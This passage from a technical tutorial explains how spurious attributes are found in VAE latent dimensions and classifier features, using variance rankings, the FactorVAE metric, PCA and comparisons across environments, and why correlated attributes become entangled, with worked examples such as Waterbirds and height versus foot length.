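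A therefore ranks first by total variance, and B ranks first by the share of variance that the label explains. Neither ranking shows which dimension is spurious. A pure background dimension, with the value 1 for water and −1 for land, would have B's numbers if the background matched the bird in 95% of the images. A foot-shape dimension would also have these numbers if its value were right for 95% of the birds.

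A second set of photographs can show whether B encodes the background. Suppose B does, and that in the new photographs the background matches the bird only 60% of the time.

| Photographs | Dimension | Class means | Variance within classes | Total variance | Share explained by the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | A | ±1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| First set | B | ±0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Second set | A | ±1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
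| Second set | B | ±0.2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.04 |

B's link with the label has almost disappeared, while A's has not changed. B's total variance is still exactly 1 because half of the pictures still show water, so the total alone does not reveal the change.

Müller and colleagues rank dimensions by Wasserstein distance, which depends on scale. If both classes have the same shape of distribution on A, this ranking would put A slightly ahead in the first set, at 2 to 1.8. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation reverses the order, with A at 1 and the other dimension at 1.8.

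### Finding the dimensions that a model does not use

Total variance is most useful for finding collapsed dimensions. The usual cut-off, a variance of 0.05, comes from *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), who trained more than 14,000 VAEs of various kinds and compared ways of scoring them. For one score, they encoded 10,000 random images and excluded every dimension with a variance below the cut-off.

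This has to be the variance of the encoder means, not of the values that the model draws at random around those means. For the random draws, the law of total variance gives

$$\text{Var}(z_j) = \text{Var}(\mu_j) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]$$

A collapsed dimension has means near 0 and an encoder variance near 1, so the variance of its means plus its encoder variance is about 1. A dimension in heavy use might have means with a variance of 0.96 and an encoder variance of 0.04, which also sum to 1. Training pushes every dimension towards this total because the prior has a variance of 1. The variance of the means therefore separates the two cases, while the total does not.

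The fixed prior also gives the 0.05 cut-off a meaning, which is 5% of the prior's variance. A neuron in a classifier has no such fixed scale, since one could multiply its output by 100 and divide the next layer's weights by 100 without changing any prediction. The same cut-off would therefore be meaningless in such a network.

Filtering out collapsed dimensions helps prevent false alarms, because a ranking by classifier weights can favour dimensions that hardly vary. But the filter can also discard a dimension that encodes a rare attribute. If an attribute occurs in a fraction $p$ of the images and shifts the mean by $a$, it contributes a variance of $p(1-p)a^2$. A hospital's tag that appears in 1% of X-rays and shifts a dimension by 2 contributes only about 0.04, so a dimension that encoded nothing else would fall below the cut-off. For rare attributes, it is safer to look at a dimension's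 extreme values before deleting it.

The difference between means and random draws also affects claims that latent dimensions are independent. Many VAE variants add a penalty to keep these dimensions statistically independent. Locatello and colleagues measured the dependence with total correlation, which is zero when the dimensions are independent. For the Beta-VAE and one related model, a stronger penalty reduced the total correlation of the random draws but substantially increased that of the means. Researchers usually look for spurious attributes in the means, where dimensions can be correlated even if the model meets its training objective.

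### Holding one attribute fixed

If a dimension encodes only the background, it should stop varying when every image has the same background. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, turned this idea into a score for disentanglement. They introduced it along with FactorVAE, a VAE with a penalty on total correlation, so other researchers call it the FactorVAE metric. The procedure has five steps:

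1. Encode a large random sample of images, drop the collapsed dimensions and record the standard deviation of each remaining one.
2. Choose an attribute and a value, such as "background: water". Collect a batch of images that share this value while all other attributes vary at random.
3. Encode the batch and divide each dimension by its standard deviation from the first step.
4. Find the dimension with the lowest variance in the batch. This counts as one vote that links the dimension to the attribute.
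5. Repeat with other attributes and values. Assign each dimension to the attribute for which it received the most votes, and report how often this assignment predicts the fixed attribute correctly.

Kim and Mnih used batches of 100 images and 800 votes. Locatello and colleagues used batches of 64, with 10,000 votes to make the assignment and 5,000 more to test it. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a dimension from being chosen merely because its values are small everywhere. Dropping collapsed dimensions avoids dividing by almost zero.

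The metric fixed a flaw in an earlier one, which gave a perfect score even when a model had separated all attributes but one. Kim and Mnih found a Beta-VAE that scored 100% on the older metric although it did not capture the orientation of the shapes in its images. The new metric is stricter because a dimension has to respond to an attribute before it can receive votes for that attribute.

The metric requires either a label for every attribute in every image or a program that can draw images with chosen attributes. Kim and Mnih had both for their main test set, which contains 737,280 drawings of simple shapes, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. They lacked such labels for photographs of faces, so they inspected latent traversals instead. The metric can therefore find the dimension for a spurious attribute only if somebody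 has already named and labelled that attribute.

Spurious correlations create a more serious problem, because holding one attribute fixed also partly fixes the other. In the earlier set of 1,000 bird images, the background matches the bird in 95% of cases. A dimension that encodes only the bird, as 1 or −1, has a variance of 1 across the whole set. In a batch where every picture has a water background, 95% of the birds are waterbirds, and the variance falls to 0.19. If the true background dimension is a little noisy, with a variance of 0.3 among images with the same background and 1.3 overall, its normalised variance in the batch is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 0.23. The bird dimension has a lower normalised variance, 0.19, so it receives the vote for "background".

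Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their metric is unsuitable when attributes are not independent. Batches with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds would solve the problem, but the Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and a single batch of 64 land images would need 32 of them.

Even with independent attributes, a perfect FactorVAE score does not guarantee that deleting one dimension will remove one attribute. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, tested metrics on artificial representations whose structure they controlled. In one experiment, each dimension equalled $(1-\alpha)$ times its own attribute plus $\alpha$ times a neighbouring one, and the FactorVAE score stayed high as $\alpha$ increased. With $\alpha = 0.3$, about 16% of a dimension's variance comes from the neighbouring attribute. Fixing the dimension's own attribute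 therefore leaves it with 16% of its variance, while the dimension that contains the same attribute as its minor part keeps 84%. The metric records only which dimension keeps the smallest share of its variance, so it still picks the first dimension every time.

Carbonneau and colleagues also stored one attribute as identical copies in four dimensions. The metric again gave a perfect score, because the score does not depend on which copy it selects. Deleting the selected dimension would leave the other three copies in place.

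### The directions of greatest variance

An attribute may lie along a combination of dimensions rather than a single dimension. Principal component analysis (PCA) searches for such combinations without labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. A VAE's dimensions often line up with such directions, and some researchers apply a similar decomposition to the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights.

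People commonly assume that the top few components contain what matters most to the model. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested that assumption on networks that had to compute two unrelated features. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The networks learned both features perfectly and used each for exactly one output, so the features were equally important to the task.

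The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the network's last hidden layer each feature explained. This is the same quantity as the label's share in the example of dimensions A and B, added up over all the neurons. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). On a plot of the first two principal components, the data formed two clusters that matched the easy feature. The hard feature made no visible difference because it appeared only in later components. Someone looking at the plot would conclude that the network computed one feature, when it computed two.

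Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing long after accuracy on it had stopped improving. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The rest has to do with how many ways a network can compute a feature. It can work out "odd or even" through several intermediate steps, which spread the signal over many directions. The gap vanished only when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted the variance from all these intermediate steps.

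How common a feature was in the training data also affected its share of the variance. The pattern appeared in several kinds of network, although some combinations of network, task and training method weakened or reversed it. These networks learned from labels, whereas a VAE learns to reproduce pixels, so the percentages do not carry over to a VAE. The same caution about interpretation still applies, because the variance a VAE devotes to an attribute can also depend on factors unrelated to the attribute's importance for a later task.

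The bias can help someone looking for spurious attributes. If water is easier to recognise than a duck's bill, the top components will tend to show water. But a target attribute can be easy to recognise too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, raise this objection against methods that treat simple features as spurious. On the same Colored MNIST images, such a method would work when the task is to name the digit and fail when the task is to name the colour. Discarding the lower components can reduce worst-group accuracy, since they may hold the harder and more reliable features.

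### Variance within a class

PCA is a better diagnostic when restricted to a single class. Nearly every photograph of a hummingbird contains the bird, so the photographs differ in its pose, the lighting and whatever else is in the picture. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used single-class PCA to search for spurious features in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

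They start from the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, a vector $\phi(x)$ of 2,048 activations. For class $k$, they multiply each activation by the weight that connects it to that class:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ now measure how much each neuron adds to the score for the class. The researchers then run PCA on these vectors, using only the training images of class $k$. If $v_l$ is the $l$-th principal component and $\bar\psi_k$ the class average, its contribution to the score is

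$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\; v_l\big\rangle$$

The contributions of all components add up to the classifier's score for the class, apart from a constant. A component with a large variance contributes nothing if its entries sum to zero. This is an advantage over plain PCA, where a component can have a large variance without affecting the output.

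The method first selects the 128 components with the highest variance out of 2,048. For each one, it starts with a grey image and changes it within a fixed limit to maximise the component's contribution. A human reviewer then examines the ten components whose generated images make the classifier most confident in the class, along with the five training images that most activate each component. The reviewer marks a component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, all five training images contain that thing, and heatmaps confirm that the component responds to it.

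Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained in 233 classes. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which were fully visible in 15% of the training images. Others linked graffiti to freight cars and eucalyptus leaves to koalas.

Neuhaus and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that ranks single neurons by their average contribution to a class. Its top five neurons for "hummingbird" all responded to similar pictures, and none detected the feeder. Ranking by average favours features that most images of a class share, so it can miss features present in only some of them, which ranking by variance brings out.

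To check that the components were harmful, the researchers collected real photographs that show the spurious object without the class object, 75 for each of 100 components. They measured how well a classifier's confidence separates these from true pictures of the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The classifier they used for the search averaged 0.630. When they removed the spurious components' positive contributions from its scores, the average rose to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. These results are good evidence that the components represent the spurious objects.

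The starting figure is low partly because a photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four classifiers, including this one, had mistaken it for the class. The correction helped stronger classifiers less, and one of the best rose from 0.921 to 0.927.

PCA restricted to one class can reveal a spurious attribute only if the attribute appears in some of the class's images but not all of them. A feeder in 15% of hummingbird images produces a variance proportional to 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. If every hummingbird had been photographed at a feeder, the product would be 1 × 0, and no component could reveal the feeder.

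Li and colleagues also use the spread within a class, but look for individual images that lie on the wrong side. In their simplified model, each image has a target value $y$ of 1 or −1 and a spurious value $Ba$, where $a$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The number $B$ sets the strength of the spurious signal. An image with mismatched values, such as a waterbird on land, ends up closer to the centre of the other class if

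$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

Such images then indicate a spurious attribute without anyone having to label the backgrounds. At a correlation of 95%, $B$ has to exceed about 1.05, so the spurious signal needs to be only slightly stronger than the target signal. At 60%, $B$ has to exceed about 2.24. If $B$ is below the threshold, every image stays on its own side and the spurious attribute goes unnoticed.

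In real data, an image can also lie far from its class centre for reasons unrelated to a spurious feature, such as blur or an unusual species. The mathematical guarantee rules this out by assuming that all images in a class have the same target value. NeuronTune's scores have the same weakness.

### Variation across environments

Each of these calculations needs only a single dataset, but none would distinguish the background from the shape of the feet if both matched the label equally often. Comparing environments can distinguish the two. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out how different the environments have to be and how much data the comparison requires.

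They treat a $d$-dimensional representation as the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part. The invariant part has $k$ dimensions and the same relationship to the label in every environment. The spurious part has the other $d-k$ dimensions, and its relationship to the invariant part changes between environments. The task is to find the invariant part from samples.

Their separation parameter $\gamma$ measures how much the environments disagree. For a spurious coordinate $j$, they take the images whose invariant part has some value $x$ and calculate the average of coordinate $j$ in each environment. $\Delta_j(x)$ is the difference between the highest and the lowest of these averages. Then

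$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\Big]}$$

where the average runs over the values of the invariant part, $X_{\text{inv}}$. In the bird example, if the invariant part identified the bird exactly, the average of dimension B for waterbirds would be 0.9 in the first set and 0.2 in the second. For landbirds the signs are reversed. The difference is 0.7 in both cases, so $\gamma = 0.7$.

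This definition is of little direct use when the spurious coordinates are unknown, so Zhou and colleagues propose an empirical proxy, $\hat\gamma$. They correlate every coordinate with the label in each environment, then find the range between each coordinate's highest and lowest correlations across environments. $\hat\gamma$ is the median of these ranges. Dimension A has a correlation of 0.5 in both sets, so its range is 0. Dimension B goes from 0.9 to 0.2, so its range is 0.7. With only these two dimensions, the median is 0.35.

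Taking the median makes the proxy robust, but it can hide a single spurious dimension. If a VAE has 32 dimensions and only one encodes the background, the median range will be close to 0 however much that dimension's correlation changes. When Zhou and colleagues prove a guarantee for the proxy, they assume that at least half of the spurious coordinates shift noticeably. The individual ranges, which they also recommend calculating, are more informative than the median for finding a particular dimension. Small samples can produce a large range by chance, so each range should be compared with its sampling error.

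The proxy can also be small either because the environments are too similar or because the network has already dropped the spurious attribute. Zhou and colleagues tracked the proxy while training a classifier on Colored MNIST with invariant risk minimization, Arjovsky and colleagues' method for learning from several environments. The proxy fell from 0.040 to 0.011 as worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, because the network was gradually dropping colour from its representation. To tell whether the environments differ enough, Zhou and colleagues calculate the proxy on an ordinarily trained network, which still encodes the spurious attribute.

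A large $\gamma$ does not guarantee that every spurious attribute will be detected, because $\gamma$ is the maximum over coordinates and one coordinate that shifts strongly is enough to make it large. Suppose the photographs also contain a photographer's watermark that appears with waterbirds equally often in both sets. The background shifts by 0.7 and the watermark by 0, so $\gamma$ is still 0.7, even though the watermark's link with the label looks as stable as the bird's.

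Checking each coordinate separately does not fully solve this. Suppose two dimensions both encode the background, with waterbird averages of 0.9 and 0.8 in the first set and 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. Each shifts by 0.7, so both are easy to flag. But their difference is 0.1 in both sets, so a classifier could use a signal that looks invariant but comes entirely from the background.

Zhou and colleagues capture such hidden directions with a matrix that adds up the differences between all pairs of environments:

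$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} \big(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\big)^\top$$

Here $\mu^{(e)}$ lists how strongly each spurious coordinate follows the label in environment $e$. The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ measures the shift across environments in the direction that shifts least. It is 0 in both the watermark example and the example with two background dimensions. A nonzero value requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, or 32 for 31 spurious dimensions. Fewer environments can suffice if the spurious attributes vary in only a few directions, but this condition then gives no guarantee.

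Variation is evidence of spuriousness only if the target attribute is stable. If the second set of bird photographs came from a worse camera, the averages for the bird's own features might also shrink, and a comparison of ranges would flag those features as spurious. Zhou and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. Someone has to know enough about how the environments differ to judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

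### How much data, and how much computing?

Under further assumptions, Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of samples per environment at which recovery becomes possible:

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Every method has a large worst-case error with far fewer samples than $n^*$. Once $n$ exceeds $n^*$, the squared error of the best method shrinks in proportion to $1/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.1 multiplies the required number of samples by 49. If the link between the spurious attributes and the label is identical in all environments, no amount of data is enough. The formula holds for normally distributed data with linear relationships, and only if the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ grows with $\gamma^2$, so that no direction stays hidden.

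Experiments support the general point that different environments help more than extra samples. On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues varied how much the colour's reliability differed between the training environments. Invariant risk minimization reached a worst-group accuracy of 61% with 2,000 images and no difference, and 76% with 1,000 images and a difference of 0.4.

On artificial data with 20 coordinates, 4 of them invariant, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen coordinates from 20%, the rate expected from random guessing, to 100%. These tests normally used four environments, whereas the condition on $\mathcal{F}$ would require 17 for 16 spurious coordinates, so they illustrate the pattern but don't test the formula itself.

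The evidence from photographs is weaker. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhou and colleagues created the "high diversity" setting by removing the bias that all environments shared. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68% to 84% even with ordinary training, which does not use environments. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the weaker correlation rather than greater diversity.

Even with enough data, finding the invariant part of a dataset can take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which this part is a single direction. An exhaustive search would find it from a number of samples that grows polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the problem's size, but the search time grows exponentially. They prove that no polynomial-time method can find the direction from the same number of samples.

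The proof assumes, without proving it, that there is a search problem no polynomial-time method can solve, in which a label depends on a hidden combination of a few coordinates among many. It also assumes that examples of the problem can be generated quickly without knowing the answer. These assumptions are inspired by the planted clique problem, the task of finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Researchers widely believe that task is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumptions from it. They also show that a simple version of their own search problem is easy, because the correlations with the label reveal the answer.

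The construction takes the hard search problem and adds one coordinate that follows the label to a different degree in each environment. That coordinate is easy to spot because its covariance with the label changes. But finding the useful direction among the many that have no bearing on the label takes too long. The theorem is therefore a limit on recovering the target attribute, and it does not imply that a shifting background dimension is hard to detect.

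Zhou and colleagues stress that the result concerns specially built worst cases. They expect Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds to be among the easier cases, where a few spurious signals shift strongly and comparing correlations across environments works. Their artificial data give some idea of what happens between these extremes. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search is easy when choosing 4 coordinates out of 20, which means checking 4,845 combinations, but choosing 4 out of 200 means checking about 65 million.

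## Why do correlated attributes end up sharing latent dimensions?

Tall people tend to have long feet. A VAE trained on pictures of people could use one latent dimension for height and another for foot length. Or it could use one for overall size and another for small deviations from it, such as feet that are long for the person's height. Both arrangements hold the same information, but the second scores better on the VAE's training objective because the prior treats the dimensions as independent, and height and foot length are correlated.

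### An independent prior favours mixing

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) introduces a general proof with the example of height and foot length. To generate a new picture, a VAE draws a value for each latent dimension independently from its own bell curve. If height and foot length each had their own dimension, the model would give tall people short feet as often as long ones. Tall people with short feet are rare in the training data, so the model would assign them too much probability and leave too little for more common combinations.

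Here $c$ denotes the true attributes behind an image, $p^*(c)$ their distribution in the data, and $z$ the latent dimensions. Proposition 1 assumes that the prior is a product of independent parts, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, and that $p^*(c)$ is not. It also assumes that some smooth, reversible function $f^*$ turns $p^*(c)$ into $p(z)$. Under these assumptions, a model can match the distribution of the images exactly if and only if its latent dimensions are entangled.

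The proof is short. In a disentangled model, each attribute is a function of a single latent dimension. The prior makes the dimensions independent, so the generated attributes are independent too, and in the data they are not. The resulting loss in average log-likelihood is

$$D_{KL}\big(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c)\big)$$

where $p_\theta(c)$ is the distribution of the attributes in the generated images. This is above zero whenever the two distributions differ. A model that is free to mix attributes can use $f^*$ itself and bring the loss down to zero.

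For two attributes that follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$, the best disentangled model loses $-\frac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$ nats per image, which is 0.005 nats at a correlation of 0.1, 0.14 at 0.5 and 0.83 at 0.9. A weak correlation therefore puts hardly any pressure on the model to mix the two attributes.

The proposition is about the likelihood, but a VAE maximises a lower bound on it, so Träuble and colleagues conclude only that such methods "might have a bias" against disentanglement. The proposition also depends on the prior being fixed and its dimensions independent. A model that can learn a correlation between its latent dimensions can fit the data without mixing attributes.

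### Many mixtures fit equally well

Proposition 1 rules out the disentangled solution but does not determine which mixture the model learns. Locatello and colleagues had already shown that the data do not determine the solution even when the attributes are independent. For example, points drawn from two independent bell curves of equal width form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves its shape unchanged, but each new coordinate is a mixture of both old ones. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images.

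Their theorem applies to any distribution with two or more independent dimensions, not just Gaussians. Infinitely many transformations, not only rotations, leave such a distribution unchanged while making every new dimension depend on every old one. An algorithm that receives only images cannot tell the original coordinates from the transformed ones. Disentanglement without labels therefore requires an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) and data that suit it.

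Locatello and colleagues found that some models did learn disentangled dimensions, but the random seed and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Correlation makes disentanglement harder because the disentangled model then fits the data worse than entangled models do, whereas it fits equally well when the attributes are independent.

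### Why VAEs choose the principal directions

A VAE favors certain directions for its latent dimensions, although nobody designed it to. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* traces this to the noise in the encoder. A VAE adds noise to each latent dimension separately, and the decoder turns that noise into errors in the image. A dimension with a large effect on the image therefore needs less noise than one with a small effect, but the KL penalty grows as the noise scale $\sigma_j$ shrinks. The total loss is lowest when the dimensions have very unequal effects, at right angles to each other in the space of images. PCA produces the same arrangement, although in a VAE with a nonlinear decoder it holds only locally, around each image.

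Suppose that height $c_1$ and foot length $c_2$ each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and that errors in both count equally. The principal directions are the sum and the difference:

$$s = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Their variances are 1.9 and 0.1. If $a_j$ is the squared effect of dimension $j$ on the output, the expected squared error from the noise is $a_1\sigma_1^2 + a_2\sigma_2^2$. Fixing the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ fixes the penalty for precision, and the smallest possible error is then $2\sigma_1\sigma_2\sqrt{a_1a_2}$.

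With the latent dimensions scaled to a variance of 1, the sum and the difference of height and foot length have squared effects of 1.9 and 0.1, so the error is $0.87\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$. If height and foot length have a dimension each, both effects are 1 and the error is $2\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$. To match the first error, the separate dimensions need a product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ that is 2.3 times smaller. This takes an additional 0.83 nats, which is exactly the loss that Proposition 1 implies for this correlation.

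Experiments support the role of the noise. The researchers allowed the encoder's noise to be correlated across dimensions, which removes the preference for any particular rotation. On dSprites, the drawings of simple shapes that Kim and Mnih also used, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain autoencoder without noise scored 0.09.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, made a similar change by giving a Beta-VAE a more flexible encoder distribution but the same independent prior. The new model could match that prior more closely, but its score on DCI, which is high when each dimension helps to predict only one attribute, fell. It dropped from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with one object in a room, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. If the prior were responsible for disentanglement, the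 scores should have risen. Much of the separation between independent attributes thus comes from the encoder's noise, and the same mechanism mixes correlated ones.

### Deleting or changing one of the two dimensions

Suppose someone wants to remove foot length from this model. Deleting the sum, by setting it to its average, leaves height and foot length with a variance of 0.05 each, or 5% of the original. The remaining variance comes entirely from the difference, so taller people now have shorter feet. Deleting the difference instead keeps 95% of each attribute's variance but makes the two identical. This raises their correlation from 0.9 to 1, the opposite of what the person wanted.

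Changing foot length alone requires moving along both dimensions. Lengthening the feet by one standard deviation raises the sum by 0.71, about half of the sum's standard deviation, and lowers the difference by 0.71, which is 2.2 times the difference's standard deviation. A person one standard deviation above average in height and one below in foot length lies 4.5 standard deviations out along the difference. A traversal of that dimension over its usual range doesn't include such combinations, so in the decoded pictures foot length hardly seems to vary independently of height.

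The dimension that encodes the difference is also the first to collapse when $\beta$ is large, because it reduces reconstruction error so little. If it collapses, the model has a single dimension for size and can no longer represent long feet on a short person.

Attributes rarely have equal effects on the pixels. Suppose the background changes an image three times as strongly as the bird in front of it, again with a correlation of 0.9. The first principal direction is then 0.96 times the background plus 0.29 times the bird. In a traversal, it would look like a background dimension with a slight flaw. Deleting it removes 99.8% of the background's variance, but also 84% of the bird's.

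### An experiment with 4,260 models

To test whether real VAEs behave this way, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on images with deliberately introduced correlations. The main study compared six kinds of VAE, each with six settings and five random starts, for a total of 180 models per condition. All had ten latent dimensions. The researchers chose one pair of attributes per dataset and made images rarer the further apart the two attributes' values were. If both attributes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the difference between them, the probability of a combination is proportional to $e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}$. The images therefore cluster in a band around a diagonal line, and a smaller $\sigma$ makes the band narrower and the correlation stronger. The other attributes varied independently.

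Their entanglement score starts from a classifier that predicts each attribute from the latent dimensions. The researchers link an attribute to every dimension whose importance to its prediction meets a threshold, then raise the threshold. A pair's score is the highest threshold at which shared dimensions still connect the two attributes. The last column gives the median score of the uncorrelated pairs.

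| Images | Correlated attributes | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| dSprites | Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
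| MPI3D (a robot arm) | Two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and fades as the correlation weakens, as expected from the theory. It is small on the other two datasets. The robot arm's two joints scored 0.16 without a correlation, and the strongest correlation added only 0.04.

Penalising dependence between the dimensions did not help separate correlated attributes. FactorVAE, which has such a penalty, separated size and viewing angle better than the Beta-VAE when they were uncorrelated (0.03 against 0.08, where lower is better) but worse at the strongest correlation (0.48 against 0.38). This fits Proposition 1, since two independent dimensions cannot each track one of two correlated attributes.

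In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at the strongest correlation, two dimensions each changed both size and viewing angle. One ran along the diagonal line of the training data and the other ran across it, like the sum and difference of the two attributes. The traversal across the line mostly stayed within combinations found in the training data.

Träuble and colleagues also measured unfairness, treating one correlated attribute as the target and the other as sensitive. Their measure is a form of demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution whatever the value of the sensitive attribute. Unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation. If the attributes were traits of people, predictions of one trait would shift with a protected trait because the same dimensions encode both.

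The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend. They average over all attributes, so one badly mixed pair among many well-separated ones barely affects them. When the researchers restricted the scores to the two correlated attributes, only DCI tracked their entanglement. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model has separated a spurious attribute from the target.

### How an entangled model can draw a combination it never received

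Some of these models could reconstruct objects whose size and viewing angle had never occurred together in training, even though their latent dimensions were mixed. Träuble and colleagues plotted the two mixed dimensions of the best Shapes3D model, with lines connecting images of equal size and images of equal angle. The lines formed a tilted grid. Unseen combinations fell where the grid would continue beyond the training data, and the decoder reconstructed them correctly.

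The two-attribute example suggests why this is possible. The sum and difference together determine height and foot length, so mixing the two attributes loses no information. If the decoder's response to each dimension is close to a straight line, extending both lines gives the right picture for a new combination. But the objective doesn't require a decoder to extend them correctly, and the evidence comes from a few selected models.

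Other decoders fail even with perfectly separated inputs. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a given position, with the horizontal and vertical coordinates entering through separate units. The training images included every horizontal and every vertical position but no spots in a central square. When given coordinates inside the square, the networks drew several spots, apparently by overlaying memorized training images that shared one coordinate with the requested position. Deeper layers had mixed the coordinates again. The networks succeeded only after the researchers changed the architecture or the training data to force them to draw each coordinate in pixel space.

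The decoder's design can also affect whether the latent dimensions mix. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes a similar test with a hole in the training data. A VAE with a standard decoder learned a highly entangled representation, while one whose decoder receives the coordinates of every pixel kept the two positions separate and handled the hole almost perfectly. The drawback, as the paper notes, is that the second model assigns high probability to a region with no data. This is the loss in Proposition 1, but here the architecture outweighed it. A model's ability to separate attributes therefore needs to be tested separately from its ability to draw new combinations of them.

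### Separating the attributes again

Since mixing alone loses no information, a few labels can sometimes undo it. Träuble and colleagues use the labels to find the two dimensions that matter most for the correlated attributes. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the attributes from those dimensions, and replace the dimensions with the predictions. In the example of height and foot length, the regression would only have to learn that height is $(s+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and foot length is $(s-d)/\sqrt{2}$.

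With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02% of Shapes3D, the entanglement score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Another 9,900 labels lowered it only to 0.15, still about twice the level of the other pairs. At the weaker correlation of σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the other pairs.

The repair fails when the mixture spans more than two dimensions, and a straight line poorly fits attributes without a natural order, such as colour. For these cases, the researchers replaced the regression with a small neural network and drew 1,000 labelled images in which the attributes were independent. The score for colour and size fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle fell only from 0.25 to 0.20. No number of labels would help if the model had dropped the difference dimension, because the information would be gone.

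Training on pairs of images is more effective. The researchers used an existing method, Ada-GVAE, on pairs that differ in exactly one attribute, without labeling which one. The method compares the two encodings, treats the dimension that changes most as the one that differs, and averages the others. If two people differ only in foot length, a model that encodes the sum and difference of the correlated attributes shows a change in both dimensions, and averaging either one spoils the reconstruction. A model with a separate dimension for foot length avoids this error, so training favors it.

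Models trained this way often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was, and unfairness dropped sharply, sometimes to zero. This worked even though the image pairs preserved the correlation. When one of the two correlated attributes changed, its new value still came from the range that the other attribute allowed, so the two images usually differed only slightly.

This kind of data exists for some problems. Neighbouring frames of a video of a robot arm, for instance, may differ in a single joint. For a person's sex or race, such pairs may be impossible to obtain, as Träuble and colleagues point out. (Human feedback on the latent dimensions during training is another way to supply the missing information.)

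### Separating correlated attributes without labels

Simon and colleagues argue that the impossibility results come from defining attributes by statistical independence. They instead define attributes by their effects on the image. Each attribute must change the image in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others, and every combination of attribute values must be possible, even if some are rare. With some further technical conditions, they prove that the images determine the attributes, except for their order and the scale of each one, even when the attributes are correlated.

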